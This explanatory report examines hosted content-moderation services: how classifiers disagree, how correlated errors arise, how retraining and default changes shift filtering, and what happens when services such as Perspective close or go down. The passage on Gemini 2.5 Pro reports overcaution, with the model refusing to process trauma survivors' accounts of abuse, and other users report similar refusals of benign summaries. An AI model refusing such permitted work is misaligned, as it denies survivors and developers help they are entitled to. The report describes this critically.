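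Two classifiers can also flag about the same number of texts without flagging the same ones. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used three open safety classifiers to judge answers from language models that look up documents before replying. Meta's Llama Guard flagged 14% of the answers, Google's ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma had a Cohen's kappa of just under 0.5, on a scale where 0 means two classifiers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 means they always agree.

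Based on those figures, both classifiers would flag an estimated 86 out of 1,000 answers, only Llama Guard would flag about 54, and only ShieldGemma about 84. Their totals are similar, but they would agree on fewer than four in ten of the answers that either one flagged.

*RAG-Safety-Bench* also found that each classifier was more sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (2024) found that disagreement between models can depend on a post's subject, so people who write about certain topics face more arbitrary decisions and are more affected by which vendor a forum chooses.

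### The same model through two interfaces

Products from the same vendor may treat the same text differently. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that Gemini and ChatGPT gave on their websites with the answers developers got through the programming interface. In October 2025, the team sent both models 100 sensitive questions and statements through each route, on topics including religion, politics and sexuality. The team examined how much the models refused or softened their answers, not how a separate classifier scored a text.

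The paper concludes that the websites moderate more strictly, but its evidence is weak. Two human judges found Gemini's website stricter for six statements and its programming interface stricter for four. For ChatGPT, the numbers were three and one. Each model answered each statement only once per interface, and language models' answers vary randomly, so chance could easily explain differences that small.

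The gaps were larger with language models as judges, but their size depended on the model. GPT-4o rated ChatGPT's website stricter for 18 statements, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rated it stricter for 78. A separate classifier labelled 78% of the answers from Gemini's website as moderated, against 89% of those from its programming interface. This is the opposite of the paper's conclusion.

The most relevant result on shared mistakes is that Gemini and ChatGPT tended to moderate the same statements, according to human judges' ratings. Lipphardt and colleagues suggest that the companies might have used similar training data or safety methods, or responded to similar regulatory pressure. Another explanation is that some of the 100 statements call for caution from any model, such as "I want to kill the leader of my country, how do I do so?"

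### Photographs of women

Image classifiers are a clearer example of different vendors' services flagging the same item. For The Guardian's *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), two journalists tested hundreds of photographs on services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of the tests were run in 2021. All three services flagged a photograph released by the US National Cancer Institute that showed how to do a clinical breast examination. Google's gave it the highest score for raciness, Microsoft's rated it sexually explicit with 82% confidence, and Amazon's labelled it explicit nudity.

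A health site that automatically removed flagged images would have lost this photograph with any of the three vendors, but the vendors didn't all make the same mistake. Amazon's label describes what is visible, and Amazon told the newspaper that its service doesn't decide whether content is appropriate. Microsoft's service labeled the photograph sexual, which is wrong by almost anyone's definition.

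The journalists also looked for the cause of the high scores. One of them, Gianluca Mauro, posed bare-chested in long trousers, and Microsoft's service scored the picture below 22% for raciness. The score rose to 97% when Mauro put on a bra and to 99% when the bra was held beside Mauro. The classifier had apparently learned to associate bras with sexual content, much as the text classifiers had learned to associate the word "gay" with hate.

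In another test, Microsoft's service scored a photograph of two women in underwear at 96% and one of two men in underwear at 14%. When the journalists posted the pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, the picture of the women got eight views in an hour and the one of the men got 655. The classifier may have caused the difference, but a single pair of posts can't establish that, and LinkedIn didn't confirm it. Microsoft said its initial results didn't suggest that false positives were more common for women.

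The journalists' pictures were not a random sample, so their tests can't show how often the vendors' errors overlap. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) gives a more systematic comparison of three nudity classifiers, using the same collection of artworks for each. Two of the classifiers wrongly flagged pictures of women significantly more often than pictures of men. The rate of wrong flags also differed between classifiers, so one may accept a painting that another rejects.

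### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

More vendors now build their classifiers on large language models, and developers can also write a policy and have a general-purpose model apply it. It will therefore matter more whether those models make the same mistakes.

The 2025 paper *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used multiple-choice questions to measure how often models make the same mistakes. In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choices would have matched a third of the time. In a larger set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, wrong answers matched 42% of the time, compared with the 13% expected by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got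 wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between them.

More recent models show the same tendency. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

These percentages don't carry over to moderation. A moderation service usually has only two options, to flag a post or not, so two services that both misjudge a post have given the same wrong answer. The relevant measure for moderation is how often both are wrong about the same post. The 60% and 87% figures don't show this because they leave out every question that one of the models got right.

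In the Colombian study, all 15 models got the same question wrong only 1.6% of the time. But a majority vote among them was right just 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to reduce differences in how models treat groups. The Colombian result suggests that this could make decisions more consistent without making them more accurate, because when most models make the same mistake, they outvote the few that are right.

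Shared errors can also distort a developer's own tests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that a model that judges other models' answers overrates less accurate models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. A forum that uses a language model to check its moderation service could therefore overestimate the service's accuracy. People would have to label at least a sample of the posts to detect the overestimate.

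The same paper simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20% of applicants got no interviews, whereas almost everyone would have got one if the rankings had been random. But all the employers were filling the same job, so some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, and rejecting them everywhere wasn't a mistake. Similarly, if a user posts death threats on every forum, the moderation services aren't making a mistake when they all flag those posts.

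### Counting the posts that every service gets wrong

Services can have similar error rates without all misjudging the same posts. Given the audit's miss rates for ToxiGen, the share of hateful texts that got past all five services could be anywhere from 0% to 33.2%. It would be about 3% if each service's misses were independent of the others'. On HateXplain, the share of acceptable texts that all five wrongly flagged could be anywhere from 0% to 41.1%.

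To narrow those ranges, researchers have to compare the services' decisions on each text. Hartmann and colleagues give only a few examples of overlapping mistakes, and Fasching and Lelkes report averages for each group. Neither study reports how many texts every system misjudged.

The closest direct measurement covers commercial classifiers built for tasks other than moderation. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) used stored results from 2020 to 2022 for 11 datasets, with three services judging every item in each dataset. The tasks were recognising spoken commands, reading emotions from faces, and classifying text as positive or negative. The last task, sentiment analysis, is the most similar to moderation, and the three services that did it came from Google, Amazon and the Chinese company Baidu.

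The table gives the joint-failure ratio for each of the four sentiment datasets.

| Dataset | Error rates of the three services | All three wrong, if independent | All three wrong, observed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 4.3%, 11.1%, 48.6% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 9 |
| IMDB | 13.6%, 21.9%, 48.4% | 1.4% | 4.3% | 3 |
| Waimai | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| Shop | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.1% | 3.9% | 43 |

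The services misjudged the same texts 3 to 43 times as often as they would have by chance. When the most accurate service misjudged a text, both of the others also misjudged it in 32% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. Switching services would not have fixed the mistake in those cases, but in the rest, at least one of the others judged the text correctly.

Services that improved from one year to the next rarely fixed the mistakes they shared with both other services. Such mistakes made up 27% of their earlier errors but only 10% of the errors they corrected. On the Waimai dataset, Amazon's service corrected 303 mistakes in a year, and for each one, at least one rival had already been right.

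Part of the overlap could reflect hard texts. Toups and colleagues chose not to adjust for difficulty, arguing that an item can be hard for one kind of judge and easy for another. When they looked at faces that all three emotion services had misread, they labelled them easily. Jo and colleagues later found with language models that adjusting for difficulty can matter a great deal but can also hide real overlap.

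Separate human judges can also make the same mistakes. Toups and colleagues also compared classifiers for skin disease with board-certified dermatologists, and the dermatologists were more likely than the classifiers to be all right or all wrong about the same image. But the classifiers agreed more often on images of darker skin, whether they were right or wrong, while the dermatologists' agreement didn't depend on skin tone. The average rate of agreement therefore may not show that agreement is higher for a particular group of people.

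Researchers could run the same kind of analysis on moderation services using the answers Hartmann and colleagues have already gathered, since all five services judged the same collections of texts. They would count the texts that every service got wrong, overall and for each group.

They would also need people to check the labels of those texts, because when a label is wrong, the services that judge the text correctly all appear to make the same mistake. When Hartmann and colleagues read their sample of misjudged texts, they judged that, depending on the service, 2% to 13% of the texts counted as wrongly flagged were actually hateful, and 7% to 12% of those counted as missed were not. Such labeling errors would probably be more common among the texts that all five services appeared to get wrong.

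## What happens to applications when a vendor changes or closes a service

Vendors of hosted moderation services retrain classifiers, change defaults and close services. Some of these changes affect how an application filters content even if its code stays the same, so a developer who tested a service and chose a threshold to suit the site can have a different filter a year later.

### A retrained classifier

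Researchers could measure how retraining changed Perspective's scores because a popular dataset had preserved the old ones. RealToxicityPrompts, the toxicity test for language models, contains about 100,000 sentences that were scored before September 2020, each split into a prompt and a continuation. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues sent the same texts to Perspective again for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of prompts scoring above 0.5, the cut-off for toxic, fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper calls this a 49% reduction, although its counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

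High scores fell the most. The table shows the scores of the full sentences, which the dataset's creators chose so that each band held 25,000 of them.

| Toxicity score | Sentences in 2020 | Sentences in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 25,000 | 48,600 |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 25,000 | 25,796 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 25,000 | 19,719 |
| 0.75 and above | 25,000 | 5,228 |

A site with a threshold of 0.5 would have flagged half as many of these sentences in 2023, and a site with a threshold of 0.75 about a fifth as many. Coral's default was 0.8, so news sites that kept it may have seen far fewer warnings. Perspective's separate threat scores shifted about twice as much as its toxicity scores, so sites that relied on them had even more reason to check their thresholds.

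These figures probably exaggerate the effect on an ordinary forum. Because the creators chose sentences by their 2020 scores, the dataset has far more high-scoring text than normal traffic. Retraining also raises some low scores, and on a forum where nearly every post scores low, the resulting new flags would offset more of the lost ones. Lower scores may also be an improvement, since correcting errors such as the high score for "I am a gay man" reduces flags.

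Researchers who compared scores from different versions of Perspective could reach wrong conclusions. HELM, a benchmark that keeps adding language models, scored each model's text with the version of Perspective running when the model was added. In April 2023, when HELM was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the text of all 37 models. The share of toxic text changed for 13 models, which altered 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd as its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Another OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, dropped three places even though its share stayed at 10.1%.

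UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, had a published worst-case toxicity of 33.2%. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text with Perspective a few months later, the figure fell to 23.6%. They found no announcement that would explain the drop. A team that scored a new method in 2023 and compared it with older published figures could have mistaken the effect of Perspective's update for progress.

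### Pinning a version

Developers can avoid unexpected model changes through version pinning, which means requesting a fixed version by name. An update then reaches the application only when the developer changes the name. Perspective didn't offer pinning, and Hartmann and colleagues note in their 2026 review that Jigsaw retrained it without a changelog. Jigsaw had an announcement group but warned that it couldn't notify users of every update.

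OpenAI lets developers choose between a fixed version of its moderation model, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, and an alias, omni-moderation-latest, which it can point to a newer model at any time. OpenAI says that fixed versions keep a model's behaviour consistent. Hartmann and colleagues criticise the endpoint because the model can change behind a single alias, but they don't mention the fixed version. Many developers may also overlook it, since the code samples in OpenAI's moderation guide use the alias.

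In the same guide, OpenAI says it plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that custom policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time". Developers who tested and set their own thresholds can therefore be more exposed to retraining than those who kept OpenAI's default flag. If an update lowers all the scores, OpenAI can lower the cut-off for its flag to match, but a forum that set its own threshold at 0.8 may miss posts it used to catch until it lowers that threshold too.

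Recalibrating a threshold requires a set of saved posts. Suppose a forum's threshold of 0.8 used to flag 30 of 1,000 saved posts but flags 12 after an update. The forum can rank the posts by their new scores and set the threshold just below the 30th post's score, perhaps at 0.66. This keeps the moderators' workload steady, but the 30 flagged posts may not be the same ones as before, so someone should read the posts that are newly flagged or no longer flagged.

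Google Cloud does not number versions of its adjustable filters separately from its models. It doesn't change the filter for a model it has already released, but it may change the filter for the next model, so a developer who upgrades may also get a new filter. ChrisMICDUP, a developer on Google Cloud's forum, used the same code and message with two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and got different safety ratings. A reply attributed the difference to likely changes in the filters.

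In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), jaehyung1.lee, the LG developer, reported that Microsoft's filter had blocked two Korean requests as high-severity violence, one for the latest IT news and the other for news about Yemen. The developer said the filter then began rating both as low severity, although LG had changed no settings. If the report is accurate, the new ratings are clearly better, but LG couldn't tell whether Microsoft had fixed an error or made the filter less sensitive to real violence. The developer asked for a history of changes, but the reply that resolved the case discussed filter settings without explaining what had happened.

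### How Gemini's filter went from on to off

A new default affects developers who never set a threshold. Google changed the default for Gemini's adjustable filters in several steps.

| Google's documentation | Models | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Guide, July 2024 | All | Block some (medium probability and above) |
| Announcement, September 2024 | Updated Gemini 1.5 models | Filters not applied |
| Guide from the time of Gemini 2.0 | Newer stable models | Block none |
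| The same guide | Most other models | Block some |
| Guide, October 2026 | Gemini 2.5 and later | Off |

In July 2024 Google described blocking at medium probability as a baseline that would work for most uses. Two months later, *Updated production-ready Gemini models, reduced 1.5 Pro pricing, increased rate limits* (Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick, 2024) announced that Google would no longer apply the filters by default to its updated models, so that developers could choose the configuration that suited them. By 2026 Google's stated reason for leaving the filters off by default was the model's "inherent safety", which suggests that most developers don't need to choose a configuration at all.

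Some developers could have lost the filter without noticing. Willison (2024) pointed out in *Updated production-ready Gemini models* that model names ending in "-latest" would switch to the updated versions within days, while names ending in "-001" would stay with the older ones. An application that used a "-latest" name and set no thresholds would have gone from blocking medium-probability content to blocking almost nothing, with no change to its code. A developer who had explicitly set the old default, "block some", in the code would have kept the filter.

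Reading the documentation didn't necessarily help. In its guide from the time of Gemini 2.0, Google still wrote in one paragraph that the default blocked medium-probability content, but further down listed "block none" as the default for newer stable models.

Google also changed its descriptions of the categories. In 2024 it defined hate speech in the Gemini API as content that is "rude, disrespectful, or profane". By 2026 the definition covered content that promotes violence or incites hatred against people because of certain attributes. A comment that swears at a bad driver fits the old definition but not the new one. Google may have corrected the wording without changing the classifier, but a developer who set a threshold in 2024 and never reread the definition could be wrong about what the filter is for.

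### From filters to refusals

With the adjustable filters off, Google's training of the model mainly determines what a Gemini application refuses to discuss. These refusals are harder for a developer to manage than filter blocks. When a filter blocks a request, the application gets an error code, so it can count the blocks and show the user a suitable message, and the developer can loosen the threshold. A refusal arrives as ordinary text, with no category, score or threshold. The developer can rewrite the model's instructions but can't be sure it will follow them.

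The change can still help some applications. A capable model may recognise a question about Treblinka as history homework when a classifier with a few fixed categories might not. Kilpatrick and Basu Mallick also reported that the updated 1.5 models refused less often than their predecessors, so a new model doesn't always refuse more often.

In May 2025 an update to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have disrupted apps for trauma survivors. Techzine's *Google's new AI model harms victim support* summarises what Jack Darcy, a software developer in Brisbane, told The Register. Darcy was building a platform on which survivors of sexual violence could record what had happened to them and turn it into structured reports for legal use. Therapists, social workers and Australian government agencies used Darcy's apps. After Google released a new preview of the model, it stopped processing survivors'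 accounts, sometimes while a survivor was still telling their story. Another developer's app, for people with post-traumatic stress or a history of abuse, began telling users that their experiences were too explicit.

Techzine presents this as a failure of the filter settings, but a post by a developer of what appears to be the same platform suggests that the model itself was refusing. In *You Gagged Our App for Trauma Survivors. Now Real People Are Suffering*, the developer writes that even with every filter disabled, the model refused to engage or produced "hollow boilerplate". Refusal by the model is the likely explanation, because a filter can withhold an answer but doesn't write boilerplate. It remains unconfirmed, since Google told the press that it knew of the report but gave no cause.

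Another user replied that the preview was for testing and not for production use. That is a fair criticism of anyone who builds a service for vulnerable people on a preview. But developers couldn't stay on the previous preview by pinning it. In the forum thread *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, one developer posted a log in which the version dated 6 May answered a request for the version dated 25 March. The developer had spent hours looking for a fault in the code. An error message would have been less convenient but less misleading, because developers would have known that the version they had tested was gone.

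Microsoft's customers can run into the same problem. One customer had the content filters turned off but kept getting the reply "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with that request". Jha (2025), a moderator on Microsoft's support forum, said the model itself was probably refusing. Developers can often tell a refusal by the model from a block by the filter by checking the reason code that comes with the response. A participant in *Safety Settings Block None no longer allowing certain safe content* recommended this to a Gemini user who could no longer get summaries of podcast transcripts.

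### The end of Perspective

Pinning can't help when a vendor closes the whole service. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day. Jigsaw cites advances in AI, lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and its own shift to new challenges. It stopped accepting requests for access or higher quotas after February 2026. It offers no direct help with migration and mentions only that Perspective inspired various other tools.

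On the page for Discourse's Perspective plugin, staff recommend that forums move to the software's AI features, in which a language model sorts posts according to instructions suited to the community, much as a written-policy classifier does. One forum owner answered that Gemini Flash 2.0 wasn't good enough and that Perspective was the forum's only toxicity tool. Staff replied that Flash 2.0 was several versions out of date and suggested the current version. If the forum switched, it would depend on another Google model with its own updates and retirement date.

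The old settings don't transfer to a new service. The Discourse plugin's guide suggests warning authors at a score of about 0.85 and flagging posts above 0.9, but those numbers have no meaning for a language model that returns a verdict. They could be wrong even for another classifier that scores from 0 to 1. Perspective also processed only the first 501 characters of each text, and Hartmann and colleagues say its documentation didn't mention this limit. A replacement that processes the whole post will detect insults later in long comments, so the forum may get more flags even if the new classifier is no stricter.

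A replacement that accepted requests in Perspective's format would save developers from rewriting their code, but it could hide this problem because the application would keep applying its old threshold to scores from a different classifier. A replacement that required new code would at least force developers to look at the settings.

Before the deadline, a forum's moderators could save Perspective's scores for old posts to compare with a replacement's. The Discourse plugin has a mode that scores existing posts and stores the results, but it doesn't check new posts while this mode is running. A replacement that matched the old scores exactly would also repeat Perspective's mistakes, including its high scores for African-American English. The forum's own record of which posts its moderators removed is a better guide if the moderators were reasonably consistent.

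Researchers also need the old scores because without them nobody can check findings that depend on Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues have published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They released record numbers and scores but not the texts, partly to respect the datasets' licences. Anyone who needs the texts has to get them from the original sources, where some posts may no longer be available. Researchers can use the archive as a fixed baseline for testing new classifiers, but they can't use it to score new texts or recover scores from earlier versions of Perspective.

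The researchers have also asked Jigsaw to release the models for each language, the instructions it gave the people who labelled comments, and its remaining data on scores. They point out that Meta handed Dynabench, a platform for testing AI models, to MLCommons in 2022 instead of closing it. If Jigsaw released the models, sites could run Perspective themselves, though someone would have to keep updating it to recognise new slurs.

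Hartmann and colleagues find no existing replacement for Perspective fully satisfactory for research. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published for public competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18, and tends to label swearing as toxic whatever the writer meant. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is free but belongs to a single company, as Perspective did. Users of models with editable policies, such as Llama Guard, rarely save old versions of the policy. For new projects, the researchers recommend downloadable models with clear version numbers, because a vendor can't retrain or withdraw a copy that someone has already downloaded.

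### When no verdict arrives

Services also fail temporarily. The longest outage documented here began on 1 November 2025, when OpenAI's moderation endpoint started returning more errors than usual. It lasted about 36 hours, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for Moderation API* (2025). The outage was partial, and OpenAI didn't publish the share of requests that failed. Shorter incidents lasted 49 minutes in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Increased error rates in Moderation API and DALL·E API* (2025), and a little over an hour in April 2026, according to Pingoru's *Elevated error rates and latency for Moderation API* (2026).

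An upgrade can also disrupt applications, including those that stay on the old version. When OpenAI launched its new moderation model in September 2024, developers in *Content Moderation API throwing Internal Server Errors* reported server errors from the new model and unexpected limits on requests to the old one.

An application that gets no verdict from its moderation service has to let the post through, block it or hold it. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts a day, 1% of them harmful, and its service normally catches 80% of those. If every request fails for 36 hours, a forum that lets unchecked posts through will publish about 12 harmful posts that the service would normally have caught. A forum that holds posts for a moderator will build up a queue of about 1,500, which is more than 12 hours of work at thirty seconds each. A forum could also hold all posts until the service recovers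 and then check them automatically, which requires no extra work but makes members wait up to a day and a half.

Whether to block messages that can't be checked depends on the site. A children's game can reasonably block them, but on a bereavement forum a 36-hour delay could leave someone in distress without an answer. If the developer doesn't choose, the software's default applies. Microsoft's built-in filter lets the request through, while WSO2's and MuleSoft's products reject it.

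OpenAI's combined service for answers and moderation scores returns an error when it fails to produce the scores. Most of the code samples in its guide check for that error and stop, so a developer who copies them blocks the content. Software that only checks whether the flag is true could treat a missing flag as a clean result.

An outage can also make many sites fail at once. If a thousand sites use the same service and all let posts through unchecked while it is down, an abusive message that any of them would normally have caught can appear on every one. Separate filters would also fail sometimes, probably more often on sites with no technical staff, but rarely all at the same time.

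### One repair and one fault for everyone

The case for central updates is strong where language changes quickly. When a vendor adds a new slur to its training data, every customer on the current version benefits, including those who have never heard the word. The upgrade OpenAI announced in 2024 similarly benefited sites with Telugu-speaking users.

A fault in a vendor's service also spreads to its customers, and small ones may not notice it. But a fault that affects thousands of customers draws more complaints than one in a single home-made filter, so it is more likely to be fixed quickly. A vendor's changes are therefore most dangerous when the harm is hard to see. People complain about outages and refusals, but it could take months for anyone to notice that a classifier has started missing threats or flagging a dialect that only a small minority on each site speaks.

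Vendors could keep most of the benefit and reduce the risk by running the old and new versions side by side for a few months and publishing what had changed. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend part of this, that vendors number their versions and announce updates consistently. The overlap should eventually end, because sites that stay on an old version keep its errors. Some updates, such as new fingerprints of child abuse images, should take effect immediately, because a site gains nothing by testing them for three months first.

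Developers can also watch for changes themselves. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that HELM keep a fixed set of texts and rescore them each time it adds a model. A forum could similarly rescore a set of saved posts every week. Since an unchanged classifier should give the same text almost the same score, a few dozen posts are enough to reveal most updates. To find out whether an update made the classifier more or less accurate, the forum would need several hundred posts labelled by people, including some in each language or dialect its members use.

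A forum with a test set can pin a version and upgrade when the new one passes. Without a test set, the forum is probably better off using the alias and the vendor's flag, because a pinned version that nobody reviews will slowly fall behind the way people write.
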